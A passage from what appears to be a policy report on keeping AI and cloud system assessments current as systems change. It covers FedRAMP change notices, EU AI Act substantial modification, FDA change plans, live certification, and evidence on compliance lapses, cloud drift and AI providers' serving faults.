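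Companies also have considerable freedom to choose what they measure. FedRAMP's guidance to companies, *Key Security Indicators*, explains that the programme does not require specific numbers in most cases, and that companies are competing to show federal customers better measurements than their rivals. This lets a company choose measures that suit its service, but also gives it a reason to choose ones on which it does well. An alert assessor might object, though the assessors in the second pilot were unsure how far to go.

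The indicators mostly concern aspects of cloud security such as networks, accounts, logs, backups and suppliers. Perplexity's certification is therefore useful evidence about how the company protects federal data, but it provides little information about whether its AI models give accurate answers or resist hidden instructions.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because people can turn some difficult questions into tests. A program could check whether the retailer's log includes every refund by comparing it each night with the payment company's list. The retailer could also automatically send the assessor's 400 messages to each new version of the model. That would show whether old attacks had started to work, but not whether someone had invented a better one. A skilled assessor would still need to look for new attacks, and could add any that succeeded to the automatic set.

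### When alerts outrun the staff

The other main objection is that software can find problems faster than people can deal with them. Teuscher cites a NIST draft according to which monitoring is meant to get risks dealt with, not just show them on a dashboard. If a company checks 2,000 resources against 50 rules, each run produces 100,000 results. If one result in a thousand is a false alarm, the first run gives staff 100 false alarms to investigate as well as the real faults.

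FedRAMP had a version of this problem, because people still had to review evidence that software could read. Its director, Waterman, said of the first pilot, "We didn't have the staff for it", and added that too many submissions were not good enough, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reports that the programme was down to 28 employees and that its budget had halved to $11 million.

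FedRAMP's approach for cloud companies is to rank faults. It recommends that Class C companies fix or reduce the most serious ones within 2 days if attackers could probably exploit them over the internet. For minor faults that attackers are unlikely to exploit, it allows up to 192 days. These periods start once the company has evaluated the fault. Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 Vulnerability Rules Make Reachability a Requirement* says companies have 2 to 14 days after detection to do this, depending on the class, and argues that there are too many findings to evaluate by hand. Endor Labs sells software that evaluates them, but its argument is plausible for a large service.

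These repair times limit the benefit of frequent checks. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next check comes 3.5 days later on average with weekly checks and 1.5 days later with checks every three days, so the shorter interval saves two days. That is a big improvement if the company will fix the fault within 2 days, but a small one if it may take 32 days, as FedRAMP's recommendations permit for some faults of medium severity. A company with a long backlog would probably gain more from another engineer than from checking twice as often.

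Companies can also ask people to approve fewer actions. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests from an agent that they start approving them without looking. Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. The same reasoning applies to alerts, but someone then has to decide which ones staff will never see.

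Software can also repair the problems it finds. Under one FedRAMP indicator, optional for some companies, software persistently checks machine-based resources and restores them to their intended state. This works well when the intended state is clear and the repair is harmless. The retailer could let software block internet access to a customer database within minutes, at any hour, and tell the engineer afterwards. Letting the same software remove any tool missing from the March assessment would be riskier, because the refund tool would disappear in the middle of customers' conversations even though managers had approved it and only the assessment was out of date.

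## The case for reassessing when the system changes

The retailer's managers approved the refund tool, so the sensible response is to keep the tool and update the assessment. Supporters of event-triggered reassessment think the approval itself should have triggered that update. They object to fixed schedules because these don't depend on when a system changes. A yearly assessment mostly repeats old work when the agent has stayed the same all year. It also leaves a refund tool added the day after the assessor leaves unexamined for a year. On average, a change made at a random time goes unassessed for six months.

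Reassessing after a change can also be cheaper, because the assessor can concentrate on what the change affects. An assessor returning to examine the refund tool, for example, could skip the login page. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the European Commission's guide to product law, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification did not affect.

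### FedRAMP's notices of significant changes

Until February 2026, a cloud company with a US government customer had to ask permission before making many significant changes to its service. Under this process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the company also had to document the change and analyse its effect on security. FedRAMP follows NIST in defining a significant change as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system".

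Companies can now notify their customers instead of asking permission. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains why. Asking permission had been one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services, and FedRAMP wanted agencies to get new capabilities "without undue delay". The document gives no figures on how many improvements companies had held back, or for how long.

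Under the final rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the company sorts each change into one of four types.

| Type of change | Examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; updates to firewall rules | Nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
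| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way; replacing a critical outside service | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days of finishing and of verifying the change |
| Class change | Moving from Class B to Class C | Undergo a new assessment |

These rules already apply to new applicants under 20x. Companies that already hold a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, although FedRAMP gives Rev5 services a grace period until 1 June. Each notice must explain why the company classified the change as it did and include its analysis of the impact. In an emergency, the company may make even a transformative change before sending the notices and completing any assessment.

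A notice is much weaker than a reassessment. FedRAMP recommends but doesn't require that an outside assessor review a transformative change beforehand, and it says the review should be limited to security decisions that need human judgement.

Suppose the retailer sold its customer-service agent to a federal agency. Adding the refund tool would probably count as a transformative change, because it lets the agent use customer data in a new way, so the agency would hear about it six weeks ahead. The move to model version B would probably count as adaptive. The retailer would have to verify that existing functions still worked, but the agency would get no advance notice and might hear about the switch two weeks afterward. Yet it was the new model that left some of March's most important findings untested. In FedRAMP's examples for AI, the category depends mainly on where federal data go, which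 is a poor guide to how a new model will behave.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment for some changes to a system. The Act's strictest rules for products on the market apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops it, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

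The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Changes to systems that keep learning after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

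In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, also shows that most high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This spares companies a great deal of work on old products, but it could also discourage them from making safety improvements that require a redesign.

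Besides setting triggers for reassessment, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring. Under *Article 72*, they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first requirements apply.

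Probably none of this would apply to the retailer's agent. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission lists chatbots among the systems whose providers must tell people they are dealing with AI, and says that changes to a system generally have legal consequences only if it is high-risk. The retailer could therefore change the model, let the agent handle refunds and widen its database access without needing a conformity assessment. But if the retailer adapted the agent to rank job applicants, the new purpose would make the system high-risk, and the retailer would take on a provider's duties.

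If the agent were already high-risk, the refund tool would likely count as a substantial modification, since Schnurr suggests counting new functions that create new or greater risks. The new model is a harder case. Schnurr discusses a similar example, where the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification may depend on whether the original assessment anticipated it. Providers therefore have to choose how broadly to define that assessment, since a broad one takes more work at the start but leaves room for more changes later.

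### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers settle some of these questions before making a change. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. According to the contents list of the FDA guidance, the protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update.

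The FDA reviews a device's predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one on a specified test. The plan would not cover an update that made the software look for tumours.

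Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specifically described modifications in the plan, so it cannot be used to approve just any future change.

The retailer and its assessor could copy this method. In March, they might agree that the agent can move to a newer model version if that version resists all 400 messages and answers questions about returns at least as accurately as version A. If version B passed, it could go live the same day. The assessor would still need to assess the refund tool, because nobody had described it or written a test for it in March.

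An advantage of this design is that the retailer sets the standard before it has a new version it is eager to release. But the tests may be out of date by the time anyone uses them, so the plan should let the assessor add new attacks to the 400 messages.

### Certificates that lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes, so their yearly or half-yearly reviews cover only slow-moving matters such as governance. Releases, incidents, training runs and further training of an existing model could each trigger a special review, in which reviewers would ask whether the company put its safeguards in place and made reasonable decisions about risk. Besides speed of change, Brundage and colleagues want the schedule to reflect how much a change could affect risk, how uncertain the evidence is and how much assurance the audit is meant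 to provide.

They combine this schedule with "live certification". The company keeps an up-to-date record of the conditions its certificate depends on, and a material change automatically flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. Other industries have precedents for this. An aviation organisation, for instance, must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements.

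Suppose the retailer's certificate of 1 March listed version A, the agent's two tools and its access to the order table. A program could compare these conditions with the live settings every night. When the retailer switched to version B, the certificate would show that the findings on hidden instructions and returns were under review, while the finding about the login page could remain valid. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes. With such a warning, the assessor might finish testing version B before the switch.

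They also caution auditors against overreacting. If fixing a spelling mistake in the system prompt always suspended the certificate, customers would soon learn to ignore its status. Automatic downgrading is most useful for conditions that a program can read and that rarely change without good reason, such as the list of tools. It is less useful for conditions such as "managers do not press the safety team to approve releases", because no setting records when that stops being true.

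### Freezing the system

A deployer can also try to prevent drift. It pins the model version and keeps the system prompt, tool list, permissions and filter settings in version-controlled files, which record who changed each line and when. Software then rebuilds the agent from these files every night. If an administrator widens the agent's database access by hand, the next rebuild reverses the change. To make the change permanent, the administrator has to edit the file, and the retailer can require a second person to approve the edit and can notify the assessor automatically. This makes event-triggered reassessment much easier, because most deliberate changes leave a record.

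The main drawback is that fixes also have to wait. Suppose researchers discover a kind of hidden instruction that fools version A, and the provider releases version B to resist it. If reassessing the agent takes three weeks, customers use an agent with a publicly known weakness for that long. Switching immediately would probably fix that weakness, but version B might have others that nobody has tested for. Nightly rebuilding can also leave a known weakness in place. If an engineer disables a compromised tool by hand at 10 pm but forgets to edit the file, the tool may be working again the next morning.

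FedRAMP's rules avoid the worst delays by exempting ordinary patches from notification and letting companies act first in an emergency. Without these exceptions, six weeks' notice of a transformative change could conflict with FedRAMP's recommendation that Class C companies deal with the most dangerous faults within two days. A plan like the FDA's could also shorten the wait, since the retailer could release version B as soon as it passed the agreed tests.

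Pinning is also temporary, because providers eventually retire pinned versions. A retailer that has skipped every new version until then has to absorb all the accumulated changes in one upgrade. Pinning doesn't cover the provider's serving software either. When OpenAI fixed the image-encoding bug in September, customers received the fix without changing any settings, and a harmful change could reach them the same way.

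A reasonable compromise is to pin the version, test each new one as soon as it comes out, and set a deadline for switching to it. The deadline should be much shorter for a release that fixes a security weakness than for one that only improves the system's prose.

### Who decides that a change is material

The company that would have to pay for a reassessment often decides whether a change is material. Under FedRAMP's rules, the cloud company classifies its own changes. It must keep records of its reasoning and give them to FedRAMP on request, so a reviewer could later discover that the company had described a major change as routine.

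Employees can also misclassify a change by honest mistake. FedRAMP lists updating firewall rules as an example of a routine change, and the engineer who opened the retailer's order database to every address was updating a firewall rule. FedRAMP surely didn't mean to excuse an open database, but an employee who considered only the type of change, and not its effect, could easily conclude that nobody needed to know. The nightly check would catch the error that the change process missed.

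Providers also have a good deal of discretion under the AI Act. For most of the listed high-risk uses, they carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The threshold for reassessment is also a little unclear. Under the definition, a change must affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, but *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. That wording could cover many more updates.

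Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria that engineers can use and lists of changes that do and do not count. He also argues that routine updates should generally fall outside the definition, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their systems. This is a fair concern, though technology companies have an interest in a narrow definition. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, which states that the views are the author's own.

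The FDA's design leaves less to the company's judgment because the agency reviews the list of permitted changes in advance. The company still has to judge whether an update fits the list, but that is usually easier than judging whether an update is "substantial". Live certification could work similarly if auditors wrote clear conditions. Those conditions would be hard to set because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, AI experts have not agreed on a materiality threshold like those in financial auditing.

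The retailer doesn't need to wait for that agreement. Its certificate could name any new model version, tool or permission over customer data as triggers for reassessment. Some of these reviews would be unnecessary, but managers would have little to argue about. For everything else, the assessor could check a sample of the changes that managers had classed as minor.

### Small changes that add up

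A system can change a great deal through a series of updates that are each too small to count as a material change. Suppose the retailer sends its 400 messages to each new version of the model, and calls the assessor only if the agent falls for at least 8 more of them than it did with the previous version. If the agent fell for none in March and each of the next ten updates makes it fall for 5 more, it will end up falling for 50 of the 400 without any update triggering a review.

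The remedy is to compare each version with the assessed configuration. The second update would then trigger a review, because the agent would have fallen for 10 more messages than version A. This works well when the retailer can measure the same thing each time. Six edits to the system prompt, a new filter and two extra permissions are harder to add up because they have no common scale.

Routine retraining can have the same effect. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company regularly retrains its recruitment tool on the last twelve months of applications. Each round looks like maintenance, but the tool's relative accuracy across demographic groups may gradually shift.

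The FDA asks makers to think about this in advance. According to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023), the draft guidance asked them to discuss how each modification would affect the others and what their combined effect would be. Baumhardt reports that the final guidance requires largely the same components. A maker can do this analysis because the plan lists the modifications. The retailer will find it harder because it doesn't yet know what its support team will want in August.

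For the AI Act, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a backstop in which someone periodically reassesses whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. Schnurr acknowledges that this would increase the burden on companies. It would also reintroduce scheduled reviews, which event-triggered reassessment was supposed to make unnecessary. FedRAMP already has a backstop of this kind, because assessors examine every 20x indicator each year regardless of how the company classified its changes. This seems sensible, because a scheduled review can be fairly light if the minor updates haven't added up to much, and no event will reliably show when they have.

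### Changes the deployer never sees

A trigger also fails if nobody who could act on it knows about the change. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and requires stronger signs of trouble before it raises an alarm about anyone with a low risk score. Under a plan declared in advance, the scoring system's vendor releases an update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system's vendor tested its product with the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well even though nobody has changed that system.

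The Act might not ensure that the alarm system's vendor hears about the update. Schnurr finds few rules in it on how companies should notify one another of modifications, and sees no direct duty on a company that modifies someone else's system to tell the original provider. The July amendments help somewhat. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaches can lead to fines. A careful provider could use this agreement to demand notice of updates, but suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

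The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer would have to negotiate such terms without legal backing. It could reasonably ask the vendor of its order-lookup tool for a week's notice of changes to the tool's instructions. A large model provider may be less willing to agree, and providers sometimes change the models they serve without announcing it.

Monitoring can make up for some missing notices. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires post-market monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, which is what the hospital would need. Brundage and colleagues would use automated monitoring to log changes in a model's behaviour and in how people use it, and to raise an alert when a system departs from the conditions in its certificate. The retailer could do this on a small scale by sending the agent the same test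 questions every night and having staff read a sample of real conversations each week.

The sample matters because a system's surroundings can change even when nobody has altered the system. In the earlier example of the grocer's assistant and the power cut, a nightly test about delivery times would have kept passing, but an employee reading that week's conversations would have noticed the questions about thawed food almost immediately.

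## How quickly cloud and payment systems drift after an audit

The faster a company's systems drift, the more it needs these backstops. The longest series of measurements covers companies that store, process or transmit payment-card data. These companies must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers firewalls, encryption, access rights, security testing and staff procedures, and assessors check them against it every year. Verizon, the US telecommunications company, sells these assessments and has published statistics on them since 2010.

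### Payment-card companies between audits

Some companies also have an interim assessment several months before the annual one. The assessor drafts a compliance report, which gives the company time to fix anything that has lapsed. Nearly all the companies in Verizon's recent data had passed an earlier assessment, so failing the interim one usually suggests that some part of their compliance has lapsed since then.

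Verizon counts a company as fully compliant only if it meets every applicable requirement. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* shows that the share of fully compliant companies was lowest in 2012, at 11.1%, and highest in 2016, at 55.4%. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* continues the series to 2023 and also gives the control gap, the average share of required controls that assessors found missing.

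| Year | Companies fully compliant at the interim assessment | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

These results come from formal assessments rather than questionnaires, so they are the best available evidence on how well systems stay compliant after an audit. But they have serious weaknesses. Verizon's data came only from its own assessments until the 2019 edition, and the 2024 edition pools data from six assessment companies. Verizon doesn't claim the sample is representative and doesn't know what share of the world's assessments it covers.

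The sample has also become much smaller. In 2018, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported that Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year. The percentages published for 2022 fit a sample of about 34 reports, and those for 2023 fit a sample of about 63. If the 2023 sample was that size, the 14.3% for that year represents nine companies. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 25%. Verizon considers its 2021 results unreliable because it had so few reports.

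Nearly half of the apparent improvement in worldwide full compliance in 2020 came from a change in which companies Verizon counted. According to Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022), the Asia-Pacific region supplied 9.3% of the data in 2019 and 23% in 2020. Companies there did far better than others, with 87% fully compliant in 2019 and 85% in 2020. If the region's share had stayed at 9.3%, the worldwide figure for 2020 would have been about 36% instead of 43.4%.

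The earliest figures are the least certain. Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* gives 7.5% for 2012 and assigns the 11.1% to 2013. It also reports that 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing, which is closer to a pure measure of lapses after an audit. Only 20% of all companies with interim assessments in 2014 were fully compliant, so some of the failures in those years were probably companies that had never passed.

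### Failures cluster

Full compliance is a harsh measure, because a company loses it by missing a single control. In 2020 the average company was missing only 4.0% of controls, but Verizon found that only 43.4% of companies were fully compliant. If each control had a 4% chance of failing, independently of the others, a company with 20 controls would have a 44% chance of passing them all (0.96^20 = 0.44), which is close to Verizon's figure. But the version of PCI DSS in force had 252 requirements. The chance of passing all of them would have been about 1 in 30,000, and Verizon would almost certainly have found no compliant companies.

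An assessor who finds one failure has good reason to look for more, because failures cluster. One reason is that a single fault can break several rules. In 2023, 27.7% of companies failed the requirement to keep an inventory of the systems that PCI DSS covers, and the same share failed the test that assessors use to check the inventory. Another reason is that companies differ greatly. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* reports that companies that failed their interim assessments in 2016 were missing 13.0% of controls on average. With 252 requirements, that would be more than 30 per company, while most companies were missing none.

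The same arithmetic makes the fall to 14.3% in 2023 look less alarming. The average company was missing fewer controls than in 2016, when full compliance was at its peak. If the 4.5% gap in 2023 fell entirely on the 85.7% of companies that failed, they were missing an average of about 5.3% of their controls, less than half the 2016 figure. Verizon suggests that companies were preparing for a new version of the standard, which brought their controls under closer scrutiny. This is plausible, but the change is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of about 63.

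### How long until the first lapse

The interim results give a rough estimate of how long compliance lasts, assuming that every company starts with a clean audit, that the interim visit comes eight months later, and that the risk of a first lapse is the same every month. If 43.4% of companies are still compliant at eight months, the median time to a first lapse is 8 × ln 2 / −ln 0.434, or about 6.6 months. The same method gives 9.4 months for 2016 and 2.9 months for 2023.

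The eight months are an assumption, since Verizon says only that the interim visit comes "several months before" the annual one. *PCI Time-Based Requirements as a Starting Point for Business-As-Usual Process Monitoring* (Ross, 2018) cites Verizon's finding for 2016 that 44.6% of companies fell out of compliance within nine months, but eWEEK, reporting on the same data, describes the other 55.4% as still compliant after a year. The 2020 median would be 5.0 months if the interim visit came at six months, and 7.5 if it came at nine.

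Ron Tosto, a Verizon manager, gave a more direct estimate in an interview reposted by Xpress-pay. He said that companies that lost full compliance had typically done so within three to nine months. That fits the calculation reasonably well but adds little independent support, because it is one manager's summary of the same assessments.

The true median time to a lapse for 2020 could well be shorter than 6.6 months. A company that lapsed in its second month and repaired the fault in its fourth would look compliant at the interim visit. Failures also cluster, so careless companies might lapse within weeks while careful ones stay compliant all year. If so, half of all companies would have lapsed sooner than the formula suggests.

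However, some of these lapses may be older than the audit. An annual assessment typically lasts a week or two, and the assessor checks only a sample of sites, devices and systems. If the interim assessor picks a different sample and finds an unencrypted server, the calculation counts it as drift, even though the server may have been unencrypted all along.

### Lapses that nobody caused by changing anything

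The most common failures in 2023 came largely from neglecting routine tasks. Verizon found that 38.5% of companies failed the check on scanning their networks for vulnerabilities, and 24.6% failed the requirement to install security patches, including critical ones within a month. But 92.3% fully complied with the ban on direct public access between the internet and their card systems. Compliance was also high for encrypting card data in transit (90.5%) and limiting access to it (87.3%).

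Verizon's figures measure something broader than configuration drift. If a company skips its scans and patches from March to June, its server settings may be the same in June as in March, but researchers and criminals will have learned more about the server's flaws. The share of companies whose settings had changed for the worse was therefore probably smaller than the share that failed.

It is harder to tell how much the lapses matter. Verizon investigated nearly 300 payment-card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the breached companies was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence that lapses lead to breaches than it sounds. Investigators who arrive after a theft know where to look and have every reason to look hard, and almost any company might turn out to be breaking one of 252 rules. A fairer comparison would examine unbreached companies just as thoroughly.

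### Why engineers change cloud settings by hand

Cloud systems have more ways to drift, because an engineer can open a firewall or create a database in seconds. Infrastructure as code is supposed to control such changes, but engineers often have good reasons to bypass it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider to describe when they do so.

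An engineer trying to end an outage applies the fix directly to the live system and may never copy it into the configuration files. Engineers also experiment with settings, such as how many servers to run, by clicking a button for each trial, which is much quicker than editing and deploying code. When they find the best value, they may forget to record it. While debugging, they turn on extra logging or create temporary dashboards, which may remain after the problem is solved.

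These accounts are credible, and most of the researchers worked at Amazon Web Services, so they know the subject well. But the interviews explain why drift happens, not how often. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift, adds that some differences arise without a human decision. Software that adjusts capacity automatically can alter live settings. Inconsistencies in a cloud provider's API can also create a resource with missing or incorrect attributes without reporting an error, in which case the live system differs from its files from the first day.

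Drift from the files also differs from drift from an audit. Suppose the retailer's engineer opened a port by hand in February and the assessor examined the live system in March. The port is a departure from the files, but it is part of the assessed configuration. If a manager then approves an edit to the files in April and software applies it, the files and the live system match, so a tool that compares them would report nothing, even though both now differ from what the assessor examined.

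The best figure on manual changes comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Its *State of DevSecOps* (2025) found that 80% of the company's customers on Amazon's cloud used infrastructure as code, but at least 38% also made changes by hand in production. Datadog searched logs from March 2025 for manual actions such as launching a server or allowing new traffic through a firewall. It assumed that at least one of each organisation's monitored accounts was in production, and counted the organisation only if such an action appeared in all of them. The true share is probably higher, because this rule would miss a company that worked by hand in production but not in its test account.

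A year earlier, Datadog had also found 38%, over a 14-day period, when only 71% of organisations used infrastructure as code. Wider use of these tools doesn't seem to have ended manual work, although the two periods are not strictly comparable. The 38% figure is also not a drift rate, because one manual change counts the same as a thousand. The logs do not show whether the engineer later updated the files or whether the change made anything less secure.

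*Demo* (2026), a paper on a tool that ranks drift by severity, reports, as industry data, that two thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. This figure is best treated as reported opinion. Even if it is accurate, the drift may be trivial, since a company with 5,000 cloud resources could be counted because someone changed one label.

### Turnover seen from outside

Researchers can also scan the internet to see which services respond from one month to the next. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this for more than 250 organisations. Its 2023 report, as quoted by TechTarget, found that "on average over 20% of externally accessible cloud services change every month". TechRadar's *Cloud changes are to blame for nearly all cyber-attacks* gives figures of 27% for transport and logistics and 24% for insurance and finance.

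Unit 42 observed these changes directly, so its numbers are better evidence than survey answers. But Palo Alto Networks sells software for tracking such services, and its summary is titled *2023 Unit 42 Attack Surface Threat Report Highlights the Need for ASM* (attack surface management). The summary's definition of "change" includes new services going online and old ones being replaced. The numbers therefore measure turnover in the list of services, and might not include a firewall rule that someone loosened on an existing server.

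If an average of 20% of services change each month, most of them could change within a year, or only a few. If every service had an independent 20% chance of changing each month, about half would have changed after three months and only 7% would be untouched after a year. But if the same 20% changed every month, perhaps because developers keep creating and deleting test servers, 80% would be untouched after a year. An auditor would face very different problems in these two cases.

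Scans of one kind of service suggest that turnover is very uneven. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet every day for a year to find publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers, and found them at 152,137 addresses. The median address responded on 5 days, and 26.4% responded on only one, but 10.3% responded on at least 90. When most addresses are this short-lived, turnover can be high even though some systems stay exposed for months.

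Xu and colleagues also found that few systems improved. For each of five known security flaws, they looked at the addresses running versions of Ollama too old to include the fix. Only 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses ever upgraded, depending on the flaw. The software in use became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer versions. Someone comparing two monthly averages could easily conclude, wrongly, that operators were updating their existing systems.

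An internet provider may give the same computer a new address, so a scan can lose track of a system that is still online. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) reports a scan for medical-imaging services. About half of the services first found were unreachable by April 2026, and fewer than 5% of the unreachable ones came back. The paper concludes that most of the disappearances reflected temporary deployments or changes of address, not owners deliberately securing the services. These scans are careful measurements, but there is no reason to think that auditors had ever approved most of these systems, so the scans are weak evidence about drift after an audit.

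Turnover seems to create risk. According to Unit 42, constant change in the cloud contributed to 45% of new high or critical exposures each month. Its next report found that the average organisation added more than 300 services a month, and that the new services accounted for nearly 32% of such exposures. The drop from 45% to 32% may not be an improvement, since the earlier figure also covered services that replaced old ones. Most new exposures in both years had other sources, possibly including newly discovered flaws in unchanged services.

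### How long faults last

The number of faults in a system at any moment depends on how often new ones appear and how long each one lasts. A company that introduces two faults a month and takes three months to repair each will have about six at a time. If it repairs them in three days, it will usually have none, although its systems drift just as often. An assessor who visits once cannot easily tell a company that rarely introduces faults from one that introduces them often but repairs them quickly.

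Measured repair times are often long. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined API credentials, the secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, which developers had accidentally published on websites. The keys stayed public for 12 months on average, and the number still active fell by only 10% in the first month. Owners of cloud keys did better than owners of keys to services such as Slack. The researchers suggest that some providers may automatically detect and cancel published keys.

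*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) measured how long companies took to correct web addresses that still pointed to cloud resources they had deleted. An attacker can claim such a resource and publish pages under the company's name. Many owners corrected the address less than 15 days after the first sign of abuse, but more than a third took over 65 days, and some took more than a year. Each fault had existed for longer than the measured time, because measurement began only after an attacker had exploited it.

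More figures are available for software patches, though patching software differs from correcting a setting. In Datadog's data, the median time to fix a vulnerable software library ranged from 19 days for one JavaScript ecosystem to 62 days for a Java one. *Beyond PCI*, a Verizon presentation by Breat, reports that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of vulnerabilities in perimeter devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet, and took a median of 32 days to do so. If that median covers only fixed vulnerabilities, the typical vulnerability lasted much longer, since nearly half remained open. FedRAMP's two-day target for the most dangerous faults looks very ambitious compared with these figures.

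None of these studies separates the time to notice a fault from the time to repair it, so they cannot show how much exposure more frequent checks would have prevented.

### What nobody has measured

No study described here starts with an audited cloud account and compares its live settings with the assessed configuration every day afterwards. Nearly all the companies Verizon studied had passed an audit, but its assessors return only once before the next audit. Unit 42 and Xu's team looked repeatedly, but from outside and without an audited starting point. Datadog could see individual changes inside its customers' accounts but did not compare them with the configuration an assessor had approved.

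There is no good estimate of how soon a typical cloud system undergoes a material change. To produce one, someone would have to record each departure from the assessed configuration and judge whether it undermined a finding. If 95% of departures were new labels and extra servers built from an approved template, a system could drift every day and still match its assessment in every important respect for a year. If one change in ten exposed a database or widened someone's access, the assessment might be out of date within a week.

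The frequent automated checks required under FedRAMP 20x should soon produce some of the data needed to measure drift. If companies kept the results and FedRAMP pooled them, researchers could tell within a few days when each setting first broke a rule, and how long the violation lasted. They would still need assessors to decide which violations mattered.

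## How AI providers change a model already in use

Even a daily record of every setting in the retailer's cloud account would omit the changes its AI provider makes. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each explained changes like these that went wrong, and Anthropic and OpenAI also described the tests they had run beforehand. These accounts are a skewed sample because they leave out harmful changes that nobody noticed.

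### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first began on 5 August, when the company's software started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread requests across servers accidentally raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

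These percentages understate how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. The fault affected few requests made through Amazon's or Google's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

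The other two faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, which occasionally made a model choose very unlikely characters, such as Thai script in the middle of an English answer. The other was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To pick each next word, a model computes a probability for every candidate and chooses among the most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those, and the bug sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. A workaround installed in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the root cause. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

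Anthropic's usual checks did not catch any of this. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault may barely lower its final score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

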